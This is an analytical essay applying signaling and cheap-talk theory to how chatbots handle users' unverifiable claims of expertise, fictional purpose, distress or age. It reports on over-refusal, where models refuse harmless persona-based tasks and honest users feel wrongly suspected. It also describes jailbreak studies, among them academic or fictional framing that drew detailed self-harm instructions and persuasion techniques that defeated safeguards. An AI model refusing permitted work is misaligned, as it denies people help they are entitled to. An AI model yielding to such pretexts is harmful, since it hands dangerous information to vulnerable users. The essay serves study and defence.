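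Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers can tell productive applicants from unproductive ones before hiring them. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Education doesn't affect their productivity, but *y* units of it cost the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. If *y\** is 1.5, a less productive worker who studied would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he takes the wage of 1 instead. A more productive worker is left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she studies, and the employer can tell them apart. Any *y\** between 1 and 2 works, and raising it within that range only adds to the productive workers' costs.

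Identity verification, which OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber requires, works as a signal because it burdens criminals more than honest testers. An honest tester spends a few minutes on it, while a criminal also gives up his anonymity. By contrast, saying "I'm a nurse" is about as easy for an impostor as for a nurse, apart from any reluctance to lie. Verification doesn't prove that anyone is a tester, but it discourages the people who have most to hide.

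Spence also separates signals, which people can alter, from *indices*, which they can't. He counts age as an index because an employer can observe it and nobody chooses it. But a date of birth typed into a chat is a signal, since the user can change it with almost no effort.

Claims that put no burden on the speaker and that the listener can't check are called *cheap talk*. If every kind of speaker wants the same response, cheap talk conveys nothing, as *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves for a model of conflict between groups. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. If it gave fuller answers to people who said they had permission, everyone who wanted a fuller answer would claim permission, and the claim would no longer distinguish those who had it. How quickly a claim loses its value depends on how many people make it falsely. The same paper shows that messages can become partly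 informative again if sending them is even very slightly more burdensome for one type of speaker than for another.

A chatbot that can't tell from the claim whether a user is honest has to respond to honest and dishonest users in the same way. *Safety Game* (2025) models an assistant that can't observe the user's intent and so chooses a single set of probabilities over possible replies, which has to work acceptably whether the user is benign or malicious.

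### When talk still informs

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, when speaker and listener have common interests, there is an equilibrium in which the speaker reveals everything, but when their interests are directly opposed, talk is no more informative than babbling. A pregnant woman asking a chatbot which painkillers are safe, for example, shares its interest in a correct answer. She has good reason to mention her pregnancy, and the chatbot has good reason to treat the statement as true.

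*Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) extends strategic classification to users who want a correct prediction, whatever it is. When these users adapt their behaviour, they can make a classifier more accurate than if they did nothing. A novelist does this when she tells a chatbot that a scene is fiction so that it won't mistake a character's despair for her own. When users want correct predictions, a company also gains by explaining its rule clearly, because users can then supply the information the detector needs.

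Most conversations lie between the extremes. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that when interests partly agree, the speaker reveals only a rough category, and that closer agreement allows finer categories. Suppose users' distress is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the chatbot wants the strength of its response to equal the distress. Each user wants a response 0.1 milder than that, and both sides' losses grow with the square of the gap. Exact reports would not be credible, since everyone would understate. But users can still credibly sort themselves into two groups:

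- Those below 0.7 say that they are coping, and the chatbot responds at 0.35, the group's average.
- Those above 0.7 say that things are bad, and the chatbot responds at 0.85.

A user at exactly 0.7 wants a response of 0.6, which is halfway between the two responses, so she has no preference between them. Everyone less distressed prefers the milder response and everyone more distressed prefers the stronger one, so nobody gains by lying. If users wanted a response only 0.02 milder, they could credibly use five categories. If they wanted one at least 0.25 milder, they could not credibly use even two. A company that makes its crisis response less unwelcome may therefore learn more from what users tell it.

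Statements are also informative when people have strong enough reasons not to lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) lists three such reasons: penalties if someone checks, the work of producing a convincing falsehood, and a dislike of lying. People come close to telling the truth when these reasons are strong, but when they are weak, almost everyone exaggerates and the listener discounts what they say. Someone who then tells the exact truth gets less credit than she deserves. If users routinely call themselves senior security engineers, a junior one who describes herself accurately may look like an amateur, so she has a reason to exaggerate too.

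*Verification Required* (2026) sets up a game between two AI agents that combines these elements. The speaker makes some claims that the listener can check and some that it can't. Each check has a cost, and the speaker is penalized if caught lying about a checkable fact. Such a penalty can deter lying even if checks are rare. Suppose a user gains 1 if a false claim succeeds and loses an account worth 20 if the company catches him. Lying is worthwhile on average only if the chance of being caught is below 1/21, or about 5%. For an attacker with a throwaway account worth 0.5, it is worthwhile at any chance below two-thirds.

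### Where the model fits badly

The best-response model requires users to know the rule, but chatbot users mostly have to infer it from notices, experiments and other users. They might misjudge the rule even if it were explained well. In a user study reported in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024), people tended to underrate the most important feature and overrate the least important one. The bias was stronger when a model had more features or weighted them less evenly. A chatbot's detector, which may respond to thousands of patterns in a text, is an extreme case of both.

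Like the loan applicants who misjudged the bank's hidden bar, users who misread the rule may change too little or rewrite their messages without benefit. Ebrahimi and colleagues showed that these misreadings can also hurt the company. If harmless users tend to change too little and harmful ones too much, the detector makes more mistakes than it would if everyone knew the rule.

Another weak point is the assumption that people calculate their best response. The standard examples are loans, school admissions and spam campaigns, for which people can prepare over days or months. A person in acute distress may type the first thing that comes to mind, or hide their distress out of shame or habit, without thinking about detectors. Milli and colleagues doubt that people choose best responses in practice. They defined the social burden as the effort or expense needed to get the right outcome, whether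 or not anyone goes through with it, so that the measure wouldn't depend on that assumption. The model is more plausible for repeat attackers, and for regular users who have met the same switch many times, than for someone in acute distress.

Another assumption of the model is that evading the detector benefits the user, which may be false for a crisis detector. Milli and colleagues exclude undeserving applicants from the social burden partly because a loan can harm a borrower who then defaults. A user who hides suicidal thoughts may likewise be worse off for succeeding. Levanon and Rosenfeld's version can describe this because it replaces the benefit with *perceived* utility, the gain users expect, which may differ from the gain they get.

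The student who asks for help sleeping but hides her suicidal thoughts thinks masking is worthwhile, because it spares her another hotline referral and she seems to lose almost nothing. She has no way of finding out whether she is right, since that depends on what the chatbot would have done if she had told it. She may have lost little if it would only have repeated a number she already has, but a great deal if it would have talked with her about those thoughts or alerted someone she trusts.

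## Claiming expertise, fiction or distress to unlock answers

Some users falsely tell a chatbot that they are nurses, that they are writing a novel or that they are desperate, hoping for an answer it would otherwise refuse or water down. Other users make the same claims truthfully.

### Stated professions

When a user says she is a pharmacist, a chatbot can infer that she probably knows the vocabulary, so the answer can be technical. It can also infer that she probably has a professional reason to ask, so a full answer is less likely to lead to harm. Most professionals who mention their jobs care about the first inference. For example, a pharmacist who asks how two drugs interact wants a technical answer rather than a referral to a pharmacist.

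Models rarely refuse ordinary medical questions, so users seldom need to claim expertise to get an answer. *HealMed* (2026) tested language models on medical questions in nine languages and counted outright refusals in 3,600 answers from each of four commercial models. GPT-4o refused most often, at 0.44%, mainly in Swahili and Zulu, and Gemini-3-Flash never refused. Claiming a profession is more likely to change how full and direct the answer is.

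Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in psychiatry in *Curbside Chatbots*. They wrote 19 cases, from chronic insomnia to first-episode schizophrenia, each in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a relative describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. They tried to keep the symptoms, duration and severity the same across versions. They asked 41 models five treatment questions about each version, three times per question, which produced 35,055 answers. Many models answered the clinician as a colleague would, and gave the patient and the relative simpler advice with more hedging.

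Nobody in these prompts claimed to be a doctor. The clinician's version was in the clipped style of a medical chart and named the diagnosis, while the patient's had misspellings and missing apostrophes. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the style or the diagnosis. It does suggest that a user might get the answer a clinician would get by writing like one, without claiming to be one. Writing that way used to take some medical knowledge, which made it better evidence of expertise than a bare claim, but a chatbot can now rewrite a worried message as a chart note.

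Sounding like a clinician may also make a model more likely to refuse. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health, and only two refused any. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests in a clinician's voice about patient care. Ten refusals are too few to establish a pattern, and the subject of the requests may have mattered more than the voice.

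Unlike those studies, *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) tested lies, using questions about food and eating disorders. Each of its 11,712 prompts combined a context with a request. Some contexts disclosed an eating disorder, while others misleadingly claimed that the user had professional authority, that a specialist had approved the request, or that the question was for a friend. Some requests were ordinary, and others asked for the kind of severe restriction that a specialist would not want a chatbot to support. Falsely claiming professional authority made Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, substantially more compliant, while Google's Gemma-2-9B still mostly refused.

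But users in this test could get harmful advice more easily with an innocuous remark about healthy eating than with a disclosure or a misleading claim. After the innocuous remark, Qwen complied with every restrictive request, Gemma with 95% and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with 84%. After a disclosure or misleading claim, full compliance fell to 30%, 17% and 3%. These lower figures pool honest disclosures with lies, so they show that the added context made the models more careful on average, but not how well each lie worked. All three are small models from 2024, and commercial chatbots may react differently.

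Mentioning an identity can also make models refuse harmless requests. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open models three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating how polite a text is, and rating how offensive it is. Each prompt asked how one of 15 personas, defined by gender, race, religion or disability, would answer, and the researchers phrased the prompts in nine ways. Each model received 127,010 prompts.

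On average, the models refused 1.4% of the logic prompts, 5.6% of the politeness prompts and 14.7% of the offensiveness prompts, but rates varied widely between models. Llama2-13B refused 87% of the offensiveness prompts, while the later Llama3.2-3B refused 0.1%. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that the choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the phrasing. Adding a persona made Gemma2-9B refuse the offensiveness task about 13 percentage points more often. Across models, the persona of a Black person led to more refusals than that of an able-bodied person (14.7% against 4.2%).

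The study provides little evidence about what users gain by describing themselves. None of its personas was a profession, and the prompts described a hypothetical rater rather than the person asking. A model may refuse to guess how a Muslim would rate an insult because the question asks it to speak for a group, not because the user seems to have bad motives. The large difference between models is more useful for this topic. A claim that changes one model's answer may not change another's, so advice that users share about which claims work can mislead people who use a different chatbot.

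### Developers' rules for claims they cannot check

OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition gives an unverified claim different weight depending on what the user wants.

A user's claims don't unlock detailed instructions that could cause serious harm. A user who says he is a chemist, or is only curious about history, gets a general overview of methamphetamine but no recipe. Context can change the answer for erotica and extreme gore, because OpenAI permits both in scientific, historical, news and artistic settings. For medical, legal and financial questions, the model should give information but leave definitive advice to a licensed professional. A company that builds an app on the model can change this rule, but a user can't. A doctor may therefore get more definitive advice from her hospital's software than she would by telling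 ChatGPT her profession.

If a request is ambiguous and nothing else forbids it, the model should assume good intentions. It should never ask about the user's intent to decide whether to refuse. A user with bad intentions could easily lie, and the question would mostly inconvenience people with nothing to hide.

OpenAI accepts that users can lie about who they are to get answers. Its model should tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for, but should not tell someone how to get away with shoplifting. A thief could therefore get the shopkeeper's answer by posing as one. OpenAI considers this misuse by the user and may act against the account. It is stricter about political persuasion. If a man gives his age and family situation and asks the model to change his vote, the model should offer general arguments but not tailor them to him. Otherwise, OpenAI points out, anyone could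 get manipulative material aimed at another person by pretending to be that person.

The rules treat an admission of a bad purpose differently from a claim of a good one. If a user asks for the volume of a sphere and adds that he is building a bomb, the model should refuse, even though it would do the same calculation for somebody else. It doesn't have to verify his intent, because hardly anyone gains by falsely claiming a bad purpose. Many people have something to gain by falsely claiming a good one, so that claim is much weaker evidence.

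OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company has specific rules partly because a model rarely knows the user's full situation, intent or later use of the answer. The release notes for the August 2026 update to these rules list a clarification of how models should handle false or unsupported premises, but no changes concerning users' claims about who they are.

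Anthropic leaves more to its models' judgement. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, it asks the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be the best policy for all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are harmless enough to fulfil even if most senders mean badly. Claude can be more open about maximum medication doses when it has good evidence that someone is a doctor, but it should bear in mind that people pose as doctors to get such answers.

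### How a claim loses its value

Anthropic's approach requires estimating who is asking, and that estimate changes once users learn which claims unlock answers. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot the same sensitive medical question. Of these, 200 are clinicians, 780 are other harmless users, such as carers and students, and 20 (2%) mean harm.

At first, hardly anyone claims a profession they don't have. Of the 151 users who say they are clinicians, 150 are and one (0.7%) means harm. The chatbot therefore has good reason to answer these users more fully than it answers others.

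Then users learn that stating a profession unlocks answers. Those who now state one are 180 clinicians, 390 other harmless users who are tired of vague replies, and 18 of the 20 users who mean harm.

| | Clinicians | Other harmless users | Ill-intentioned users | Share who mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who asks | 200 | 780 | 20 | 2.0% |
| People who state a profession at first | 150 | 0 | 1 | 0.7% |
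| People who state a profession later | 180 | 390 | 18 | 3.1% |
| People who state none later | 20 | 390 | 2 | 0.5% |

Of the 588 people who now make the claim, 3.1% mean harm, which is above the base rate. The claim used to be evidence of good intent but is now weak evidence of harmful intent. If the chatbot keeps answering more fully when people make the claim, it will give the riskier group fuller answers than the safer group.

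Bayes' rule shows when this happens. The odds that a claimant means harm are the odds before the claim, multiplied by

P(claim | harmful) / P(claim | harmless).

A claim is reassuring only as long as people who mean harm make it less often than people who don't. At first, 5% of the ill-intentioned users and 15% of the harmless ones made the claim, a ratio of about 0.33, so the claim cut the odds that a user meant harm to a third of what they were. Later the figures were 90% and 58%, a ratio of 1.55, so the claim raised those odds by about 55%.

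In the simplest models of cheap talk, a claim that everyone makes carries no information. Here the claim makes harmful intent more likely, because the people with most to gain from the answer make it most often. If more harmless users lied, so that 702 of the 780 made the claim instead of 390, it would look less suspicious, and the share of claimants who mean harm would fall back to exactly 2%.

The claim is still some evidence of expertise, because 31% of the people who make it are clinicians, compared with 20% of everyone who asks. A chatbot can reasonably use a stated profession to choose its vocabulary, even when it should no longer use that profession to decide whether to give out dangerous information.

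A share of 3.1% doesn't justify refusing everyone who states a profession either. That would turn away 570 harmless people, including 180 clinicians, to stop 18 others, or about 32 harmless people for each one stopped. This might be worthwhile if the answer could help someone kill many people, but not if the worst outcome is an unwise diet. The effect also wouldn't last, because the 18 could ask again without claiming a profession.

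The figures are hypothetical, and the direction of the change depends on who adapts. If the users who copy a claim are mostly harmless, the claim could stay reassuring for years. A company can't assume this or infer it from the number of claims alone, because that number goes up whether or not the users copying the claim are mostly harmless.

### Fiction and hypothetical questions

A crime writer who asks how a character might poison a rival wants a believable scene, but a poisoner could ask the same question to learn what works. The system has to infer which of them is asking, or at least how the answer will be used. Novelists, screenwriters and people who play role-playing games say they are writing fiction because, without that context, the chatbot may treat a character's threat as the user's own or respond with an encyclopaedia entry instead of a scene.

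Unlike a claim to be a nurse, a claim to be writing fiction can be true without making an answer any safer, because working instructions inside a story work just as well outside it. Whether the text would help someone carry out the act is therefore often more important than whether the story exists. OpenAI draws roughly this distinction. It allows gore in artistic contexts, since a gory scene doesn't equip anyone to do anything, but makes no artistic exception for actionable instructions. Most novelists lose little by this, because a poisoning scene needs motive, fear and consequences, and few readers would notice if the dose were wrong.

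Academic and hypothetical questions are harder to handle because they ask for the facts themselves. People who study suicide, teach about it or work to prevent it may have legitimate reasons to ask about methods. In 2025, Annika Schoene, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, tested how ChatGPT responds when a user claims such a purpose. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AIs gave scarily specific self-harm advice to users expressing suicidal intent*, she first asked directly for help with ending her life, and ChatGPT referred her to the 988 crisis line. She then said in the same chat that the request was hypothetical and academic, and within minutes ChatGPT gave her detailed instructions tailored to a fictional person she had described.

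Schoene and the ethicist Cansu Canca, also at Northeastern, then tried similar conversations on several popular chatbots. The academic framing frequently got past the safeguards, even when they had begun by saying they wanted to hurt themselves. Futurism, a technology news site, reported in August 2025 that only the free version of ChatGPT and Pi, a companion chatbot, had kept refusing. The paid version of ChatGPT did not, although Futurism identified the model behind both versions as GPT-4o. The two versions may have had different safeguards or settings, or the difference may have been due to chance.

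These were demonstrations by experts looking for a weakness, and they don't show how often a suicidal person would find it. But people outside a laboratory have used pretexts too. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died in 2025, allege in their lawsuit against OpenAI that he got past ChatGPT's safeguards by saying he was writing a story.

The Northeastern result is troubling because the chatbots had already received strong evidence of danger, then gave more weight to a weak claim. Suppose there was a 50% chance after the first message that the user was at risk, and that people who are safe are three times as likely as people at risk to follow such a message with an academic explanation. The explanation would then lower the chance to 25%, which is still far too high for a chatbot to start describing methods.

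Schoene and Canca reported their findings to the companies, which changed their models. According to the Los Angeles Times, the prompts from the test now shut down the conversation about self-harm. This fix may be narrow, because a company can block the reported prompts without training its model to give less weight to academic claims in general. Only a test with new pretexts could show whether the companies did more than that. Futurism rechecked ChatGPT that summer and still got a dangerous answer, but it used a question from a separate Stanford study in which the user only hints at being in danger, so the result doesn't show whether academic framing still works.

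Canca suggested a waiting period for such information, like the one some American states impose on gun buyers. Suicidal episodes are often brief, so a delay could save a life without the system having to work out who is telling the truth. Researchers would lose some time, and novelists could work on another chapter while they wait.

### Distress as a reason to answer

Users also describe distress to get an answer. After a refusal, a user may add that he is in terrible pain, that he has nobody else to ask or that a child is in danger. Some users say such things truthfully, to show how urgently they need help, while others make them up so that a refusal will seem cruel.

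Chatbots normally become more cautious when they detect distress, so feigning it may backfire. The effect was large when Pucci and colleagues put their food questions to three small models. With a neutral context, Qwen and Llama answered every ordinary question, and Gemma refused outright only 5% of them. When the context disclosed an eating disorder or made one of the misleading claims, Qwen and Llama refused about 46% of the same kind of question and Gemma refused 94%. An eating disorder isn't the same as acute distress, but if models treat the two alike, users who feign distress to get risky information are likely to get less of it.

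Users may also apply moral pressure, such as warning that thousands of people will die. OpenAI tells its models not to let such arguments change how they interpret the rules. A real emergency still affects the answer, but it doesn't unlock anything OpenAI has forbidden. When someone reports a gas leak, for example, the model should give basic safety advice and direct them to the emergency services.

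Models do not always follow such rules. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng and colleagues (2024) rewrote harmful requests using 40 persuasion techniques, including emotional appeals. With ten attempts per request, they succeeded more than 92% of the time against GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. That figure is for all the techniques combined, and the models are now several generations old.

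Direct evidence on feigned distress is thin. A good test would send current chatbots the same forbidden request with and without a distressed appeal, changing nothing else. Neither of these studies did that or observed real users. The best-documented cases of people feigning distress to chatbots come from testers such as Schoene and Common Sense Media, who do it to see whether the crisis response appears, whereas a manipulative user wants to avoid that response.

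### Feigned symptoms in medicine

Doctors have studied a similar problem, *malingering*, for much longer. It means feigning or exaggerating symptoms for an outside reward, such as compensation, drugs or a lighter sentence. How common it is depends heavily on what people stand to gain. In a 2002 survey by Mittenberg and colleagues, American neuropsychologists who had assessed 33,531 people in a year estimated that 29% of personal-injury cases, 30% of disability cases and 19% of criminal cases probably involved malingering or exaggeration, compared with 8% of medical cases with no claim or charge. These are clinicians' judgements and not confirmed lies, but the pattern matches what the best-response model would predict.

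Some tests for malingering rely on the fact that people who feign a condition often don't know what it looks like. In a typical test, the patient looks at some pictures and later has to pick which of two he has seen. The task seems difficult, but most people with real memory problems do well on it. Someone pretending to have a bad memory may do worse than they do, and sometimes worse than chance.

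Sollman and Berry (2011) combined the research on five such tests. On average, the tests correctly identified 69% of people who were feigning and 90% of those who were not. In many of the studies, the researchers had told volunteers to feign, so the figures may not hold for people with real money at stake.

As with a detector of suicidal thoughts, the precision of a test for feigning depends heavily on how common feigning is. At the survey's rate of 8% for ordinary medical cases, a test this accurate would flag more honest people than feigners.

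| People feigning, out of 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Honest people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 207 | 70 | 75% |
| 80 | 55 | 92 | 38% |
| 10 | 7 | 99 | 7% |

A chatbot has less evidence to work with than a neuropsychologist, who can spend hours with a patient, read the medical records and give several tests. The chatbot sees only a few paragraphs of text, and users can imitate any pattern it has learned to associate with distress. It also can't tell whether the base rate of feigning is nearer to 30% or 1%. The medical figures are therefore better read as an optimistic limit on how well a chatbot could spot feigned distress.

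### When suspicion falls on honest users

If a chatbot treats these claims as suspicious, most of the people affected will mean no harm. Even after the claim in the dilution example had become a warning sign, 570 of the 588 people making it were harmless. The people wrongly suspected include clinicians who need a precise answer, novelists writing about violence and people who have just disclosed something painful. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how people experience refusals when seeking mental-health support, users reported that a refusal felt especially invalidating when the system had mistaken their intentions for risky or malicious.

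Warning people about impostors can also make them suspect genuine cases. In *On Being Sane in Insane Places* (1973), the psychologist David Rosenhan described telling a teaching hospital that he would send it healthy people pretending to be ill. Of the next 193 patients, 41 were confidently identified as impostors by at least one member of staff, but Rosenhan said he had sent nobody. The journalist Susannah Cahalan later found serious discrepancies in his account of the wider study, so there is little reason to trust the numbers. The effect is still plausible, and a company that trains its model to look out for fake nurses could make it suspect real ones too.

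A company can arguably avoid most of this suspicion if its chatbot gives everyone the general facts and nobody the dangerous details, because the chatbot then doesn't have to judge whether a user is really a nurse. This is close to what OpenAI's rules require, and *HealMed*'s low refusal rates suggest that most people with medical questions wouldn't notice the limits. Clinicians also lose less than it seems, because they have reference books and colleagues. The argument is weaker for a doctor who is treating an overdose at night and needs exactly the figures that the chatbot withholds. A way to verify her profession would help her more than the benefit of the doubt.

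Another reply is to ask people what they need. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, a mental-health professional considered a case in which a chatbot had refused to tell someone where to find methamphetamine. She said that in her own practice she would ask what the person hoped to get from the drug. If he wanted it because his landlord would accept it instead of rent, for example, he would need help with housing. Her approach is compatible with OpenAI's ban on asking about intent, which covers only questions that decide whether the model will refuse. She would not supply the drug whatever the answer was, and asks so that she can help with something else, which gives the person less reason to lie.

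Claims of distress need different treatment from claims of expertise, because wrongly doubting distress can do much more harm than wrongly believing it. A chatbot that believes someone who is pretending to be suicidal usually just gives a kind reply and a telephone number to a person who doesn't need them, but someone who is telling the truth may die if it disbelieves them. Believing a false claim does more harm when it affects other people, as can happen when ChatGPT alerts a trusted contact, but a needless phone call is still the lesser harm. A chatbot can therefore take every expression of distress at face value, provided that it responds with care and doesn't treat the distress as a reason to release dangerous information. Feigning distress then doesn't help anyone get that information, and people who really are in distress don't have to prove it first.

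## Hiding intent or age to avoid a restricted mode

Users who feign a profession or an emergency have to make a false claim, but those who mask their intent or age may only need to omit information. A man who wants to harass someone can ask his question without saying why. A fifteen-year-old has to do slightly more and enter an earlier year of birth. If the masking works, the system treats both as harmless adults.

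### Intent that the text doesn't show

A locksmith's apprentice and a burglar may use exactly the same words to ask how a common lock works, so a detector cannot tell them apart by the question alone. It has to use other evidence, such as the user's stated purpose, the rest of the conversation and the account's history. The user decides what to reveal in the first two, and a new account has no history.

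Silence about purpose is very weak evidence of harmful intent, because most harmless people don't explain themselves either. Suppose 2% of the people who ask a question mean harm and none of them gives a reason, while 90% of harmless people don't give one. Silence then multiplies the odds of harm by 1/0.9, which raises the chance from 2% to about 2.2%.

Detectors that respond to admissions mainly catch people who are careless, impulsive or unaware of the detector. OpenAI's rules require a model to refuse a simple calculation if the user has mentioned building a bomb, but the user then learns from the refusal which remark to leave out next time.

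Hiding a bad purpose helps a user only if the system assists most people but would refuse someone who revealed that purpose. If the system refuses everyone or answers everyone, the user gains nothing by hiding it.

### Evidence spread over a conversation

A detector that judges each message separately can miss a pattern that is clear from the whole conversation. Suppose one user in 1,000 wants to harass someone, and a user asks six questions, each three times as likely to come from a harasser as from anyone else. One question raises the chance that the user is a harasser from 0.1% to 0.3%, which is far too low to act on. If the six questions were independent evidence, they would multiply the odds by 3⁶, or 729, and raise the chance to about 42%.

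Real questions are rarely independent. A woman who fears that her former partner is tracking her phone may ask all six, and so may a novelist writing about a stalker. Once someone has an innocent reason for the first question, the other five are much less surprising. If those five together add only as much evidence as one independent question, the chance is 0.9% instead of 42%. A company that treats the questions as independent will catch more harassers but also flag many people like these two women.

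Account-level detection also uses evidence from earlier chats, as OpenAI's safety summaries do. But a summary can only record what the user has revealed, so it does little against someone who has never revealed anything relevant or who abandons the account.

Nobody knows how many users successfully hide harmful intent. A successful case looks like an ordinary conversation unless the harm comes to light later.

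### How ChatGPT predicts age

Much more is public about age. Companies explain in outline how they infer it, and outsiders can test them by opening accounts with a chosen age. In ChatGPT, the process works as follows:

1. The user states an age. Anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 goes straight into the teen mode, which OpenAI relaunched with more features in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).
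2. A prediction model looks for signs that the stated age is wrong. Besides the account's age and patterns of use, it may consider the general topics the user talks about, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page.
3. If the model estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT turns on the teen mode. OpenAI says it does the same in cases of doubt.
4. The prediction can change. An account that has had the adult version for months may move into the teen mode, and its owner then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.
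5. An adult can appeal through Persona, an outside verification company, which may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the teen protections and OpenAI stops predicting that account's age.

In January 2026, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to age prediction* that misclassified users would always have a fast and simple way to verify their age. By November, however, its help page stated that adults whom an updated prediction had moved into the teen mode could verify at any time, but others had to check whether their account offered the option.

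The teen mode reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm and content that promotes extreme dieting. It also restricts sexual, romantic and violent role-play. The August version added study tools and break reminders, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers or imply that it has feelings. A student who mostly wants help with chemistry therefore loses little by giving her real age, unlike one who wants romantic role-play.

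### Minors whom the system treats as adults

OpenAI hasn't published error rates for its age prediction. The best available figure is from the Wall Street Journal, which reported in early 2026 that the system had at one point classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* relays that figure and an estimate of 100 million teenage users a week, which together would mean about 12 million misclassified teenagers. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

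The reports don't say whether the 12% covers all minors or only those who hadn't given their real age. This matters because the system doesn't need to detect minors who give their real age. If 30 of every 100 minors claimed to be adults and the system missed 12 of the 100, all 12 would be among those 30, so the false-negative rate for minors who mask their age would be 40%.

A small outside test found even worse results. In Common Sense Media's autumn 2026 assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers posed as young adolescents on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days, during and after school hours, and wrote about middle-school homework, puberty, summer camps and needing their parents to drive them places. None of the accounts moved into the teen mode, even after testers wrote that they were 13.

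ChatGPT acknowledged the user's stated age in its replies, but this didn't change how the system classified the account. Common Sense Media warns that parents could take such replies as proof that the teen protections are on.

The test can't provide a false-negative rate because the assessment doesn't report how many accounts it used, and there were probably few. If there were five, and the system had an independent 50% chance of catching each one within a week, it would miss all five only about 3% of the time. With a 20% chance, it would miss all five about a third of the time. The result is therefore good evidence against quick, reliable detection but much weaker evidence about detection over several months. An adult tester who sends hundreds of prompts in a week may also use ChatGPT differently from a real child.

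Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it chooses the safer version when in doubt, since an account that gives its owner's age as 19 in one place and 13 in another is clearly reason for doubt. Either the system weighted the registered age heavily, or it takes longer than a week to react to such evidence.

There is also little evidence about how many minors pretend to be adults. CaraComp's *How to Bypass Age Verification* (2026) reports that a third of British teenagers have got past an age check. CaraComp sells face-recognition software, and the figure covers online age checks in general, so it is weak evidence about chatbots. Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) includes among its open questions how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age.

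Minors could gain more from posing as adults if ChatGPT offered erotica. OpenAI had planned such an "adult mode" for early 2026, but its own wellbeing advisers warned that minors would find a way to access it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the company postponed the launch indefinitely in March, partly because of internal concerns and technical problems.

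### Adults whom the system treats as minors

OpenAI hasn't published the false positive rate either, meaning how often adults are placed in the teen mode. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that this happened to some adults during the global rollout, and that they worried about giving up privacy to get out.

Even a small error rate could affect many users. If ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, including 100 million minors, a system that misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags a hypothetical 5% of the adults would misclassify 12 million minors and 45 million adults.

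| | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Teen mode | 88 million | 45 million |
| Adult version | 12 million | 855 million |

About a third of the people in the teen mode would be adults. That is a much smaller share than in the earlier example of suicidal thoughts, because minors are far more common than users in a suicidal crisis.

An adult misclassified as a minor can prove her age, accept the restrictions, stop using the service, or try to appear older to the system. For example, a teacher who prepares eighth-grade homework every evening might start to avoid the subject if she thinks it got her flagged. There are no public figures on how many adults choose each option.

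### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats

Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, has a much stricter limit for minors. After several families sued it, the company announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Until then it had relied on the date of birth that users entered, and Hwb, a Welsh government education site, warned parents that children could easily enter a false one.

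Character.AI added a model that infers age partly from the type of characters a user chats with, according to TechYes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. Adults whom the model mistook for minors could verify their age through Persona, but PiunikaWeb (2025) found that some could not because the option was missing from their settings. It was still missing after they logged out, cleared their browser data and updated the app. The company was introducing the option gradually.

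The best-response model suggests that minors have more reason to lie about their age when the restrictions are harsher. A teenager on ChatGPT keeps most of the service, while one on Character.AI loses its main feature. Anthropic's chatbot Claude is for adults only, so a minor who admits her age loses the whole service. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says the company asks users to verify their age when it detects signs that they may be under 18.

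Many minors did give Character.AI their real age. Over 2.1 million of its more than 21 million American accounts had a stated age under 18, according to court figures cited in Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). Many of these users probably registered before the ban, when they had less reason to lie, so the figure is weak evidence of how honest new users are.

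The same problem affects a proposal from Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. Fowler, whose colleagues at Common Sense Media ran the tests, wants OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it can show that its teen protections work. Without better age checks, this ban would keep out teenagers who tell the truth and put the rest in the adult version, which has no teen protections. Fowler also wants OpenAI to detect teenagers faster or check ages more strictly before giving access, which would make a ban more effective.

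### Age can be checked, intent can't

A typed date of birth is as easy to fake as a typed purpose. Unlike a purpose, though, a date of birth can be checked against official records, which a user can't change by writing something in a chat. The check doesn't have to reveal the exact date. Discord, a messaging service, lets some users confirm their age group through Apple's App Store, which shares an age range but not the birthday. People can still fool a check against a face and a document, but doing so takes far more effort than typing a false year.

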